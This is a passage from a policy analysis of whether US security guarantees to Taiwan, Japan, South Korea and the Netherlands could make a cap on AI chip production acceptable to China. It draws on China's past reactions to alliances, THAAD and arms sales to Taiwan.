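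Anti-ship missiles rank low because their main use is to stop an attacker from crossing the sea. The Quincy Institute's *Active Denial* (2022) proposes an American strategy for Asia along these lines, intended to make a Chinese offensive fail while reducing the risk of escalation. But defensive weapons can also help an attacker. Jervis observes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield. A protected country may also take risks elsewhere. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once fortifications kept France out of Germany, the countries of central Europe would see their foreign policies differently. Chinese commentators have a similar worry about American protection. In 2014 the Chinese army's newspaper compared US allies to foxes exploiting a tiger's might.

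Whether missile defence for an ally harms a third country depends on what it protects. Jervis reports that some supporters of arms control opposed defences around cities but accepted them around missile silos, where they made retaliation more certain. By the same reasoning, interceptors that can protect only a Japanese airfield should trouble China less than a radar that could help the United States shoot down Chinese missiles headed for American cities. China objected to the THAAD system in South Korea because it saw the system's radar as a threat of this second kind.

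Long-range conventional weapons and nuclear weapons are hard to rank by how much they threaten China. Nuclear weapons are more destructive, but some Chinese planners may fear conventional weapons more because an American president would be more likely to use them. The harm also depends on what exactly is promised to the ally. Consulting Seoul about nuclear planning would harm China far less than moving warheads to South Korea.

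The treaty with Taiwan comes last even though it need not involve weapons. The harm to China would be political, and the treaty's wording could do little to reduce it. For the same reason, a modest shipment of arms to Taiwan could harm China more than a larger one to Japan. A negotiator trying to limit the harm would have to consider both the recipient and the weapon.

### Net change in commitment

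So far the ranking counts only the protection that a guarantee adds. A chip cap could also remove some of the protection that an ally gets from its chip factories. The net change in commitment is N = G − L, where G is the protection that the guarantee adds and L is the protection that the cap removes.

Suppose Chinese planners see a 60% chance that the United States would fight for a certain ally, and 10 points of that come from American dependence on the ally's chips. A cap removes those 10 points. If a new guarantee adds 10, the chance returns to 60%, so N is zero and China faces the same risk of war with the United States as before. If the guarantee adds 25, N is 15 and China is worse off. If it adds only 5, N is −5 and China gains, even though the ally has a new American promise. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, because how much protection chips give Taiwan is disputed.

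The objection looks weaker when L is large, but Beijing may not give Washington much credit for it. A president announces a guarantee publicly, on a single day, while dependence on an ally's chips fades over years without being documented. Chinese officials would have to explain to their own public why they accepted the promise, and they would have nothing equally visible to show that offsets it.

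The ally and China may also disagree about the size of L. If Taiwan thought a cap would reduce its protection by 20 points, it would ask for a guarantee worth 20. If China thought the cap would reduce that protection by only 5, it would see the same guarantee as a net gain of 15 for Taiwan. Taiwan has reason to overstate the loss to get more from the United States, and China has reason to understate it to get more compensation.

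The guarantee may also outlast the cap. If the cap collapsed after five years, the ally could rebuild its chip production and recover some of its importance to the United States, and it would probably keep the treaty, the bases or the missiles. A guarantee that left China no worse off while the cap lasted could therefore leave it worse off afterwards.

N measures only how likely the United States is to fight. It leaves out the symbolic harm to China of a treaty that treats Taiwan as a state, and the harm from new weapons that would make American intervention more effective but no more likely. A guarantee that only restored Taiwan's lost protection could still seriously harm China if Washington chose one of those forms.

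### How Beijing describes US alliances

As a matter of doctrine, China objects to American alliances in general and to some kinds of guarantee in particular. The general objection rests on a principle called indivisible security, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) states in *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper*: "Security of one country should not come at the expense of that of others." The ministry also rejects "bloc confrontation" as contrary to the spirit of the United Nations Charter. Xi had presented the initiative in 2022. Zha (2023), in *The Chinese Offer of a Global Security Initiative*, notes that the phrase "indivisible security" had been more common in Russian usage in recent years.

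This principle is close to Jervis's description of the problem, but Chinese officials apply it in one direction. In Jervis's account, Chinese missiles frighten Japan just as American missiles in Japan frighten China. Official Chinese commentary seldom considers that China's own military growth may have led its neighbours to seek protection, though Tokyo could quote the same principle against Beijing. Read literally, the principle would rule out any guarantee that made a third country even slightly less secure. But the ministry asks countries to respect only "legitimate and reasonable" concerns, so Beijing could decide that a particular guarantee was compatible with the principle.

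The more specific objections appear in a white paper of November 2025, China's first on arms control since 2005 (Rust, 2025, *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*). *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (China's State Council Information Office, 2025) accuses "a certain country", evidently the United States, of raising tension in the Asia-Pacific by strengthening its military alliances, practising extended deterrence (threatening retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, on behalf of allies) and stationing ground-based intermediate-range missiles in the region.

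China bases its objection to missile defence on the logic of nuclear deterrence. Its State Council Information Office accuses Washington of deliberately blurring the line between defence and strategic offence, and calls on it to stop developing Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. The office also "firmly opposes" extended deterrence and the sharing of nuclear weapons with allies, and urges countries to withdraw nuclear weapons stationed abroad. It adds that China has never offered another country a nuclear umbrella. These objections support placing missile defence, long-range missiles and nuclear arrangements in the upper half of the ranking. They also suggest that China would protest even if Washington only restated its nuclear promise to Japan or South Korea.

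China can protest against American alliances without making its signature depend on them. The white paper's main demand on nuclear disarmament is that the countries with the largest arsenals make deep cuts first. Other nuclear powers should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The paper also calls for "undiminished security for all", a phrase Chinese negotiators could use to bring American alliances into almost any arms control talks, including talks about chips.

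China has not always opposed these alliances. During the 1970s it came to see the Soviet Union as its main enemy, and the US-Japan alliance became useful. When Deng Xiaoping visited Japan in 1978, he called the alliance and Japan's military expansion "natural". In 1980 Chinese leaders praised the security treaty as effective against the Soviet Union, and the Chinese military urged Japan to double its defence spending. Even when Beijing distrusted the alliance, some Chinese analysts valued it as a "bottle cork" that kept Japan from becoming a military power in its own right.

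This support faded as relations with Moscow improved after 1985, and disappeared with the Soviet Union. Then the alliance became linked to Taiwan. In April 1996, a few weeks after a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, President Clinton and Prime Minister Hashimoto signed a joint security declaration. They had planned it earlier, largely because of North Korea, but Beijing took it as directed at China. New defence guidelines the following year provided for cooperation in "situations in areas surrounding Japan", which Chinese observers feared could include Taiwan. Beijing responded with a "New Security Concept" that rejected military alliances as a basis for peace. By 2007 a Chinese government analysis had called the alliance a "long-term threat".

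China's attitude to US alliances also varied by ally. It long objected less to the alliance with South Korea, partly because that alliance was aimed mainly at North Korea. It became more critical of the alliances with Australia and the Philippines after 2010, when both countries began to work more closely with Japan and tensions rose in the South China Sea. Chinese officials came to insist that US alliances "should not hurt the interests of third parties".

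The record suggests that Beijing judges an alliance largely by its target and geographical scope. A promise to defend only Japan's main islands should therefore provoke less Chinese opposition than one that extends to the Taiwan Strait. The record gives less reason to hope that China would welcome new guarantees as it did the alliance in 1978, when it was directed at China's enemy. A chip cap would give Washington and Beijing a common interest in limiting computing power, but the guarantees would still protect the allies mainly from China and North Korea.

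### How China has reacted to American military moves

The most systematic evidence comes from *Anticipating Chinese Reactions to U.S. Posture Enhancements* (2022), a study that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, carried out for the US Army. Gunness, Frederick and colleagues looked in Chinese and Western writing for the factors that make Beijing respond more or less aggressively to changes in American forces and agreements in Asia, and tested their ideas on 14 cases from the previous two decades.

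The researchers settled on six factors that Chinese leaders consider. Three are the military threat from American and allied forces, signs of hostile intent, and the strength of the American commitment to defend allies. The other three are threats to the Communist Party's legitimacy, to China's economic development and to its influence in the region. The researchers also tested domestic unrest and concern for China's reputation for resolve, but dropped them because the evidence was thin or of little use for prediction.

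In the eleven cases that concern the six factors, Gunness and colleagues found strong support for the relevant factor in five, moderate support in five, and weak to moderate support in one. The weakest result was for the American commitment to allies, the factor that most resembles a security guarantee, in the dispute that followed Japan's nationalisation of the Senkakus. After the United States made a strong and clear commitment to defend the islands, China reduced its economic pressure on Japan but remained aggressive in other ways. Other factors may have mattered at least as much as the commitment. Still, the episode offers little support for the idea that a firm promise must provoke Beijing, and the promise may even have restrained it.

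The evidence on Taiwan points the other way. In 2019 and 2020 the Trump administration sold Taiwan more than $15 billion of arms, sent senior officials there and increased naval patrols nearby. China sanctioned American arms companies, held exercises near the island and, in 2020, flew aircraft across the middle of the Taiwan Strait 40 times. Gunness and colleagues found strong support for the view that Beijing was reacting to a threat to the Communist Party's legitimacy. This is the main empirical reason for placing a treaty with Taiwan at the top of the ranking.

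The same American action can provoke different reactions at different times. US bombers flew over the South China Sea in 2015 and again in 2020, and China responded more aggressively the second time, probably because it saw American intentions as more hostile. Conversely, when Rodrigo Duterte's government in the Philippines eased China's fears for its regional influence, China reduced its political and economic pressure on the country. A guarantee announced alongside a US-China agreement might therefore cause less alarm than the same guarantee during a trade war.

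Gunness and colleagues advise that short- and medium-range surveillance systems, and agreements that let American forces operate in a country, combine high deterrent value with a low risk of an aggressive response in most places. Weapons that could hit China's command systems, especially those that control its nuclear forces, carry perhaps the highest risk. This ranking broadly matches one based on Jervis's variables. The researchers add that a base may deter China less than it appears to, since the host government might refuse to let American forces use it in a war elsewhere.

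They also found that China's level of concern is a poor guide to how aggressively it responds. Chinese leaders also consider how much leverage they have over the country involved and whether a response might escalate. China responded to American work on hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, by developing its own and strengthening its nuclear forces. Such a slow response could matter more than an angry one. Beijing might accept a chip cap together with new guarantees, protest little in public, and spend the following decade building missiles to offset the guarantees.

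The researchers acknowledge that their study has limits. It makes no definite predictions, does not directly examine changes in nuclear posture, and includes cases in which American forces did not change. Because outsiders know little about how Chinese leaders make decisions, the researchers had to infer motives largely from public statements and behaviour. They also chose cases partly because these suited a particular factor, which makes it easier to find that the factor mattered.

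The more serious difficulty for a chip cap is that none of the 14 cases was a bargain in which Washington paired a military step with something China wanted. The researchers classified Chinese reactions by intensity, which is a poor guide to willingness to sign a treaty, because a government can denounce a new base and keep negotiating, or say almost nothing and walk away. China's suspension of nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan is a closer comparison, but Washington had offered nothing in exchange for accepting the sales there either. Studies of military reactions can help American officials choose a less provocative guarantee, but not work out how many chips China would want in return for tolerating it.

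## Taiwan, Japan and South Korea compared

China treats the three chip-producing allies differently. It claims Taiwan as its own territory, has disputes with Japan over islands and wartime history, and has long tried to weaken South Korea's ties to the United States. It might therefore find a US security guarantee for Taiwan unacceptable even if it would tolerate the same guarantee for South Korea.

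### Taiwan and the silicon shield

Taiwan has the most to ask for, because it has no defence treaty. It could seek a public commitment that the United States would fight if China attacked. Failing that, it could ask for faster arms deliveries, starting with the $14 billion package that Washington has delayed. China would object to either because the island would become harder to take. It would also object on grounds of sovereignty, because it sees a foreign promise to defend Taiwan as a promise to keep China divided.

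Chinese officials enforce this position even where nobody's security is at stake. When Palau hosted a summit of Pacific island states in September 2026, it seated the envoys from Beijing and Taipei in separate blocks at the opening ceremony. China's envoy still called the Taiwanese presence "very inappropriate" and said there would "always be consequences" (Graham-McLay, 2026, *China warns of 'consequences' for Taiwan*).

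Taiwan may already get some protection from its chip industry. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" for this idea in 2000. In theory, China would hesitate to attack because a war would cut off chips its economy needs, and the United States would defend the island because American companies need those chips even more.

There are good reasons to doubt the theory. American forces helped Taiwan in the crises of 1954–55 and 1958, when the island had no chip industry. A war would probably wreck the factories, so a president who cared mainly about chips would have more reason to prevent a war than to fight one. Goldstein (2026) argues in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that guarding TSMC's plants cannot justify American intervention. He fears that the company's investment in Arizona, now about $250 billion for ten plants, will draw the United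 States into a war over interests that matter little to most Americans.

Many people in Taiwan have the opposite fear, that the Arizona plants will make the island less necessary. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wants to bring up to 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States and has threatened tariffs of up to 100% if that fails. Taiwanese officials expect a slower shift and estimate that Taiwan will still make about 80% of the two countries' advanced chips in 2036 (Modern Diplomacy, *Taiwan Seeks Strategic AI Role in U.S. Trade Deal*). In July 2026 Taiwan's economy minister said that American capacity was unlikely to match TSMC's on the island (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). The Stimson Center thinks that joint work on AI could even strengthen the shield by giving Americans a larger stake in Taiwan's safety.

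A cap's effect on the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry would depend more on who made the chips than on how many were made. Suppose plants in the United States can make 10 million H100-equivalents a year. If the American side makes 100 million without a cap, those plants supply 10% of the total. If a cap limits the American side to 25 million and Washington allocates production to US plants first, they supply 40%, and Taiwan becomes much less important even with no new US factories. But if every country cuts production by the same proportion, Taiwan keeps its share, and its chips become scarcer and more valuable. The cap might then remove almost none of Taiwan's protection, which would weaken its claim to a new guarantee. The cap would also not cover the processors that TSMC makes for phones, cars and ordinary computers.

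A cap might even make Taiwan safer in one respect. If Taiwan's chip factories give the United States a growing lead in AI, Chinese leaders could come to see a blockade as a way to stop the lead from growing. They would have less reason to impose one if a cap limited the lead by agreement. Nobody knows how strong this motive is, and Taipei would find it hard to rely on this argument in public.

### How Taiwan could take part

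Whether Taiwan could sign would be an issue even for a cap with no security guarantees, because China does not recognise Taiwan's government. Negotiators have solved similar problems before, mostly by choosing wording that let each side keep its own view of Taiwan's status.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) offers the best precedent, because China and Taiwan are both full members. Its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), did not require members to be states. Article XXXIII, which the trade bulletin SUNS (1990) reprinted when Taiwan applied, also let a government join on behalf of "a separate customs territory possessing full autonomy" in its external trade. Taiwan applied as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, a name that lists the islands its government controls.

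China had asked to resume its own GATT membership in 1986. It wanted the organisation to consider Taiwan's application only after that, and only with Beijing's approval. On 29 September 1992 the GATT Council set up a working party on "Chinese Taipei", and its chairman declared that everyone acknowledged there was only one China (SUNS's *GATT Council Establishes Working Party on Accession of "Chinese Taipeh"* (1992)). Under the compromise China accepted, the two applications could proceed side by side, but the Council would consider and approve China's before Taiwan's, as SUNS (1992) explained the following month. WTO ministers approved China's membership on 10 November 2001 and Taiwan's the next day.

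The timing of the 1992 compromise is encouraging for a chip cap. President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of F-16 fighters to Taiwan in the same month, yet the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the GATT arrangement had China's cooperation. So Beijing accepted Taiwan's participation in one agreement while the United States was arming the island. But the GATT talks had lasted more than two years by then, and China badly wanted to join GATT itself. China would accept a similar formula for chips only if it wanted the cap about as much.

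A cap would also have to include Taiwan sooner than the WTO did. Taiwan waited more than nine years for its WTO seat, but a limit on AI accelerators would achieve little unless it covered the island from the first day. The drafters would need a clause that let Taiwan join, perhaps by opening the agreement to any "separate manufacturing territory", and China would have to accept that wording at the start. If Beijing insisted on going first, Taiwan could be approved a day later, as it was at the WTO in 2001.

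Taiwan could instead accept the limits without joining. The MIRI draft would copy Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA, which has proved easy to extend. The United States at first inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites itself and later handed the task to the agency. In 1998, according to Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, Taiwan accepted the agency's stricter inspection rules through a simple exchange of letters. It meets the highest standard of safeguards even though Beijing keeps it out of the agency, according to Defense One (2020). A chip inspectorate could exchange similar letters with Taipei, but they would need a different name for Taiwan. The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement* (1972) calls it the "Republic of China", which Beijing would never accept in a new document.

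Washington has already used a similar arrangement for chips. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on securing the AI supply chain. Taiwan has not, but in January 2026 it signed a separate statement with the United States endorsing the declaration's principles, and in June it attended the group's Washington summit as a non-signatory (TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026)). A separate statement might also suit a chip cap, but the content of this one would not, because Taiwan's Presidential Office presented it as part of building "non-red supply chains", meaning ones that avoid China.

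### The January 2026 agreement and China's objection

The trade and chip agreement of 15 January 2026 tested how far careful wording can satisfy Beijing. The American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, which serve as unofficial embassies, signed it instead of the two governments. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, most Taiwanese goods would face American tariffs of no more than 15%. Taiwanese companies building chip plants in the United States could import up to 2.5 times their planned capacity free of any future chip tariff during construction, and 1.5 times their new capacity after that.

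China still objected. At a press briefing the next day, its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China firmly opposed any agreement "with sovereign connotations and an official nature" between Taiwan and countries that have diplomatic relations with Beijing. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 16, 2026* (2026), the ministry's transcript, contains no threat of retaliation. China's Taiwan Affairs Office used harsher language, calling the deal a "selling-oneself contract" that would hollow out the island's industry, according to the Taiwan Security Monitor. Xi still met Trump several times later in the year.

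Unofficial signatories did not prevent a protest, but the protest appears to have done Washington little harm. Read narrowly, Guo's formula covers agreements between Taiwan and particular countries, which would still allow letters between Taipei and an international inspectorate. China has also applied the principle unevenly. In 2013, when Taiwan had a president who favoured closer ties with the mainland, Beijing let New Zealand and Singapore conclude trade agreements with the island under its WTO name. The greatest difference between a cap and the January deal is that China would take part in negotiating the cap and could help write the formula.

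The agreement also suggests what Taipei would want from a cap. Taiwan promised investments in January, but much of what it was to receive in return depended on later American decisions. In June, Washington had yet to announce the chip tariff, and Taiwanese negotiators were still working out the details of their exemptions (CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026)). In July the vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that a new 10% American tariff on certain goods was not final either (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026)). By September, Lutnick expected a further $20 to 30 billion of Taiwanese investment (Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026)).

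After that experience, Taiwan's leaders might refuse to cut chip production until an American guarantee was in force. That order would be the worst for Beijing, because the guarantee would harm its interests before the cap had brought it any benefit. Taiwan's parliament could also be an obstacle. Opposition parties there have already complained that the January deal might erode the island's advantage in chips, and a cap would reduce production directly.

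### Japan and the dispute over Taiwan

Japan already has a treaty, so it could ask for something smaller. The easiest request to grant would be another statement that the treaty covers the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands. In Tokyo in April 2014, President Obama became the first sitting president to say so in person. The United States recognizes that Japan administers the islands but takes no position on who owns them.

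Tokyo might want more than that. It could ask for a larger role in American nuclear planning, or for help with long-range missiles, which threaten China far more than a restated clause does. The Taipei Times reported that Japan has begun to deploy its own long-range missiles in Kumamoto, in the south-west. A promise that tied Japan more closely to the defence of Taiwan would be the most damaging, and China's conduct since November 2025 suggests how it would respond.

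On 7 November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told a parliamentary committee that an emergency over Taiwan "could constitute" a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. Under Japanese law, such a situation allows the armed forces to fight in defence of another country even if nobody has attacked Japan. Earlier prime ministers had avoided applying the phrase to Taiwan in public. *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026) reports that Takaichi gave a Chinese naval blockade as a possible case.

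China demanded that she take the words back and threatened to "strike back decisively" if Japan intervened. It told its citizens not to travel to Japan, banned Japanese seafood again and stopped exporting dual-use (civilian and military) goods to a list of Japanese companies (ChinaFile's *Is There An Off-Ramp for China and Japan?* (2026)). It also restricted exports of rare earths and other minerals. Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same period of 2026. Shipments of dysprosium and terbium oxide, which go into high-performance magnets, almost ceased.

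The pressure has hurt particular industries more than the Japanese economy as a whole. Magnet supplies became unreliable and airlines cut flights to China. But total foreign visits to Japan fell by only 2.5% in the first ten months of 2026, because tourists from elsewhere largely replaced the Chinese (Ganglani, 2026, *Why Xi's brief APEC handshake with Takaichi reflects a frozen China-Japan relationship*). Despite the pressure, Takaichi won a landslide election in February 2026 and has not withdrawn her remarks.

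A year on, neither side had given way. On 6 November 2026 China's foreign ministry repeated that Japan must "correct" its words and deeds on Taiwan (Xinhua's *China says Japanese authorities fail to correct wrongdoings* (2026)). Two weeks later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Takaichi and Xi shook hands but held no talks. Reuters' *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026) reports that she arrived without the dancers and bouquets that greeted other leaders, and sat seven places from Xi, near the end of the table. She told reporters that Japan's position had not changed since 1972, when it said that it "fully understands and respects" China's view that Taiwan is part of China. Her government hoped such statements would calm the dispute, but Beijing wants her to withdraw her remarks on Taiwan (Jiji Press's *1 Year On, Hopes Fading for Early Japan-China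 Summit* (2026)).

China imposed more than a year of economic penalties on Japan over one answer Takaichi gave in parliament, because it concerned Taiwan. She had moved no forces and signed nothing, and the United States had made no new promise. A guarantee for Japan that mentioned the Taiwan Strait would therefore be far harder for Beijing to accept than one confined to Japan's own territory.

However, the severity of the response is an unreliable measure of that cost. Graham Fletcher, a former Australian ambassador to China, gives several other reasons for that severity in the Lowy Institute's *When it comes to Japan, China finds it hard to think straight*. Beijing wanted to dominate a new and hawkish leader early and to discourage Japan's military build-up. The remark was more offensive coming from Tokyo because Taiwan had been a Japanese colony after 1895. Punishing Japan also carried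 less risk because China's relations with Washington had just stabilised.

Fletcher's last point, that China kept negotiating with the United States throughout the dispute and directed its anger at the ally, matters most for a cap. If China did the same after a new guarantee, the cap might survive, but Japan would lose trade and want compensation from Washington. Ganglani also reports fears in Tokyo that Trump's relationship with Beijing will divide the allies. No guarantee to Japan has yet addressed those fears, and a chip deal between Washington and Beijing could deepen them. Part of any new promise would then only restore the confidence that the deal had taken away.

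### The alliance as a restraint on Japan

Beijing has at times seen some benefit in American protection of Japan. Thomas Christensen's *China, the U.S.-Japan Alliance, and the Security Dilemma in East Asia* (1999), the classic account of the Chinese view, is based largely on interviews with Chinese military and civilian analysts. He found that they distrusted Japan more than they distrusted the United States, mainly because Japan had invaded China in the 1930s. They thought Japan had built fewer forces of its own because it relied on American ones, and many feared what it would do if the Americans left.

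The analysts accepted an alliance in which American forces did most of the military work and Japan had a limited role. They worried when Washington pressed Tokyo to do more, as it did after 1996, because the alliance might then stop containing Japanese military power, like a cork in a bottle, and instead protect it until it was ready to hatch, like an eggshell. By the late 1990s Chinese observers increasingly feared this second outcome.

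On this view, how much a guarantee to Japan would hurt China depends on who supplies the forces. If the United States based another air squadron in Japan so that Tokyo could postpone buying its own long-range missiles, China might lose little or even gain. If the United States helped Japan build those missiles, China would face both a stronger neighbour and a stronger alliance. Christensen's evidence is more than 25 years old, and Chinese officials seldom make the argument now, but they still fear Japanese power. In January 2026 Guo accused Japan of trying to "remilitarize" when a reporter asked him about its new military logistics agreement with the Philippines. Washington has spent those 25 years asking Japan to take on more of its own defence, so Beijing would want to know that a new guarantee was meant to reverse that policy.

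### South Korea and THAAD

South Korea's main enemy is North Korea, so its requests need not concern China directly. Seoul could ask the United States to keep its 28,500 troops in the country, consult it more closely about nuclear weapons or send more missile defences. China has already punished South Korea for accepting American missile defences, in the best-documented case of it retaliating against a country for accepting American protection.

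In early 2016 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon and launched a long-range rocket. That July the United States and South Korea announced that they would deploy THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles as they descend. One battery would go to Seongju, in the south-east, where it could protect American bases and ports in the southern half of the country, but not Seoul.

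China objected mainly to the radar. Outside experts estimated its range at several hundred kilometres in the mode used to guide interceptors, enough to cover North Korea. In its early-warning mode, the range might be two or three times as long, reaching well into north-eastern China. Chinese specialists feared that the radar could track their missiles shortly after launch and help American defences tell real warheads from decoys. The United States answered that it would use only the shorter-range mode. It already had two radars of the same type in Japan. China had protested against the second of these in 2014 but had not punished Japan for it, so the military threat probably does not explain the whole reaction. Beijing may also have thought that South Korea would be easier to sway because it depended more on Chinese trade.

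The retaliation was informal, which made it hard to challenge. Korean pop stars lost concerts and television appearances in China. The conglomerate Lotte had given up a golf course for the battery, and Chinese officials closed most of its supermarkets in China, usually for supposed breaches of fire rules. Lotte sold the business the next year. In March 2017 China told travel agencies to stop selling group tours to South Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors fell from about 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017.

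The Hyundai Research Institute, a South Korean think tank, estimated in spring 2017 that the dispute could cost South Korea 8.5 trillion won that year, about $7.5 billion or 0.5% of its economic output, and China 1.1 trillion won. Both figures were forecasts made during the dispute, and they depend on how long the measures were assumed to last. China kept buying goods it needed, including Korean memory chips, and South Korea's total exports to China rose in 2017. This suggests that South Korea's position in the chip supply chain gives it some protection from Beijing as well as some value to Washington, and a cap on AI accelerators could reduce both.

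China and South Korea repaired relations even though the THAAD battery stayed in place. Moon Jae-in, who became president in May 2017, delayed the remaining launchers but installed them in September, after another North Korean nuclear test. On 30 October his foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, told parliament that South Korea was not considering further THAAD batteries, would not join the American missile defence network and would not turn its security cooperation with the United States and Japan into a three-way military alliance. These became known as the "three noes". The next day the Chinese and South Korean foreign ministries published a statement repeating their differences over THAAD and agreeing to restore normal exchanges.

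South Korean officials described Kang's words as an account of existing policy, while China treated them as a commitment. In August 2022, after the more conservative Yoon Suk Yeol became president, China's foreign ministry said that Seoul had also promised to limit its use of the battery already in place. Yoon's government replied that the three noes were neither an agreement nor a promise, and that THAAD was for self-defence and not negotiable. In 2023 it completed the environmental review that had kept the base's status temporary. China did not lift its ban on group tours to South Korea until August of that year, almost six years after the supposed settlement.

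China was willing to accept losses of its own to punish South Korea for a defensive system aimed mainly at North Korea, which supports the objection to a chip cap. But China settled while the system stayed in place, in return for assurances about what Seoul would not do next, and this weakens the objection. Beijing seems to have cared a good deal about whether the system was the first step towards a larger network. It might therefore object less to a guarantee with a clear upper limit than to a smaller one with no limit, provided that both sides wrote the limit down.

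Later events suggest that China does not react this way to every American promise to Seoul. It criticised the Camp David summit in August 2023, where the United States, Japan and South Korea agreed to consult one another in a crisis, but imposed no comparable penalties. In late 2025 Trump approved South Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines, and China's public response was mild. By November 2026 Xi was receiving President Lee Jae Myung far more warmly than Takaichi. Xi may be trying to keep Seoul and Tokyo apart, which would give him a reason to tolerate American promises to South Korea that he would punish if they were made to Japan.

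### Protection in place of nuclear weapons

A more general argument is that China benefits from US guarantees because they keep its neighbours from building nuclear weapons. South Korea's history supports this. President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the Nixon administration withdrew about 20,000 American troops. The United States used pressure and reassurance to stop him. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, and in 1976 it gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The United States also shut down a Taiwanese programme in 1988, although it no longer had a defence treaty with the island.

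The same bargain reappeared in 2023. In January President Yoon said that South Korea might acquire its own nuclear weapons if the threat from the North grew worse. In April he and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration. It gave South Korea a regular part in discussions of American nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In polls, around 70% or more of South Koreans say they want their country to have nuclear weapons, though support usually falls when the question mentions sanctions or the loss of American troops.

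Japan has less public support for nuclear weapons but more of the material needed to make them. It owns over 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. Experts who secretly studied the option for the Japanese government in the late 1960s advised against it, partly because Japan could rely on American protection. The subject is no longer entirely taboo. In December 2025 Japanese media quoted an unnamed official in Takaichi's office as saying Japan should have nuclear weapons. Her government said its non-nuclear policy had not changed, and Beijing condemned the remark.

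As a hypothetical example, suppose a cap left South Korea feeling exposed, with a 10% chance of building nuclear weapons over the next decade, and a new US guarantee cut that chance to 6%. This would reduce the expected harm to China by 4% of the harm a South Korean arsenal would do. If the guarantee itself did less harm than that, China would be better off with it. The argument therefore works best for promises that would harm China little, such as consultation or a steady number of troops, and is weak for long-range missiles.

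Chinese officials have never publicly accepted this reasoning, and they condemned the Washington Declaration. The United States opposes nuclear weapons in Seoul and Tokyo for its own reasons and would continue to do so without a cap, so China has little reason to give up chips for a benefit it already has. The argument would be stronger if the cap itself weakened the allies' confidence in the United States, or if Washington seemed likely to leave.

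### The Netherlands for comparison

A cap would also need the Netherlands, where ASML is based. China accounted for more than a third of the company's revenue in 2024, so the Dutch government would also give up a lot. Yet a security guarantee for the Netherlands would hardly affect China. The Dutch might ask the United States to keep its forces in Europe or to restate its commitment to NATO, and both promises concern Russia. Beijing could gain if those promises kept American ships and aircraft away from the Pacific. It would object only if NATO offered in return to do more in Asia, which Chinese officials have opposed for years.

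The Dutch might have more use for protection against economic pressure. In autumn 2025 their government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese factory, which left European carmakers short of parts. American help against such retaliation would also be useful to Japan and South Korea, and would pose no military threat to anyone.

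The entries on cost and gain below are judgements drawn from these cases.

| Country | Likely request | Third-party cost to China | China's possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | A commitment to fight, or faster arms deliveries | Very high, because it touches sovereignty and makes invasion harder | Small; Washington might restrain Taipei from declaring independence or seeking nuclear weapons |
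| Japan | Restated cover for the Senkakus, nuclear consultation, long-range missiles | Low for a restatement, high for missiles or any link to Taiwan | Slower Japanese rearmament and no Japanese nuclear weapons |
| South Korea | Steady troop numbers, nuclear consultation, missile defence | Low to moderate if confined to the peninsula, higher for radars that can see into China | No South Korean nuclear weapons |
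| Netherlands | US forces in Europe, help against trade retaliation | Very low, unless NATO takes on a larger role in Asia | American forces stay committed to Europe |

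## Beijing's record of tying arms control to Taiwan

China has often made agreement on arms control depend on concessions over Taiwan, a tactic called issue linkage. It has broken off talks on nuclear weapons, arms exports and military safety after American arms sales to the island or high-level visits there. If it treated a chip cap the same way, a new guarantee to Taiwan could end the negotiations. But China has also signed arms control treaties within months of large American arms sales and moves to strengthen US alliances.

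When Beijing suspends arms control talks over an arms sale to Taiwan, the sale may be the real reason or a convenient excuse to leave talks it already wanted to quit. Which is more likely depends largely on what China was getting from the talks at the time.

### Talks that China broke off

| American action | What China stopped | For how long | What ended the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, September 1992 | Its part in five-power talks on arms exports to the Middle East | Permanently | Nothing; the talks lapsed |
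| $6.4 billion arms sale, January 2010 | Scheduled military exchanges and talks on arms control | Most of 2010 for the military exchanges | Preparations for President Hu Jintao's visit to Washington in January 2011 |
| Visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House of Representatives, August 2022 | Military talks, climate talks and cooperation against crime | Three months for climate, about 15 for most military talks | Two meetings between Xi and President Biden |
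| Several smaller arms sales, December 2023 to June 2024 | Talks on nuclear arms control | More than two years | Possibly a new nuclear dialogue, announced in November 2026 without a date |

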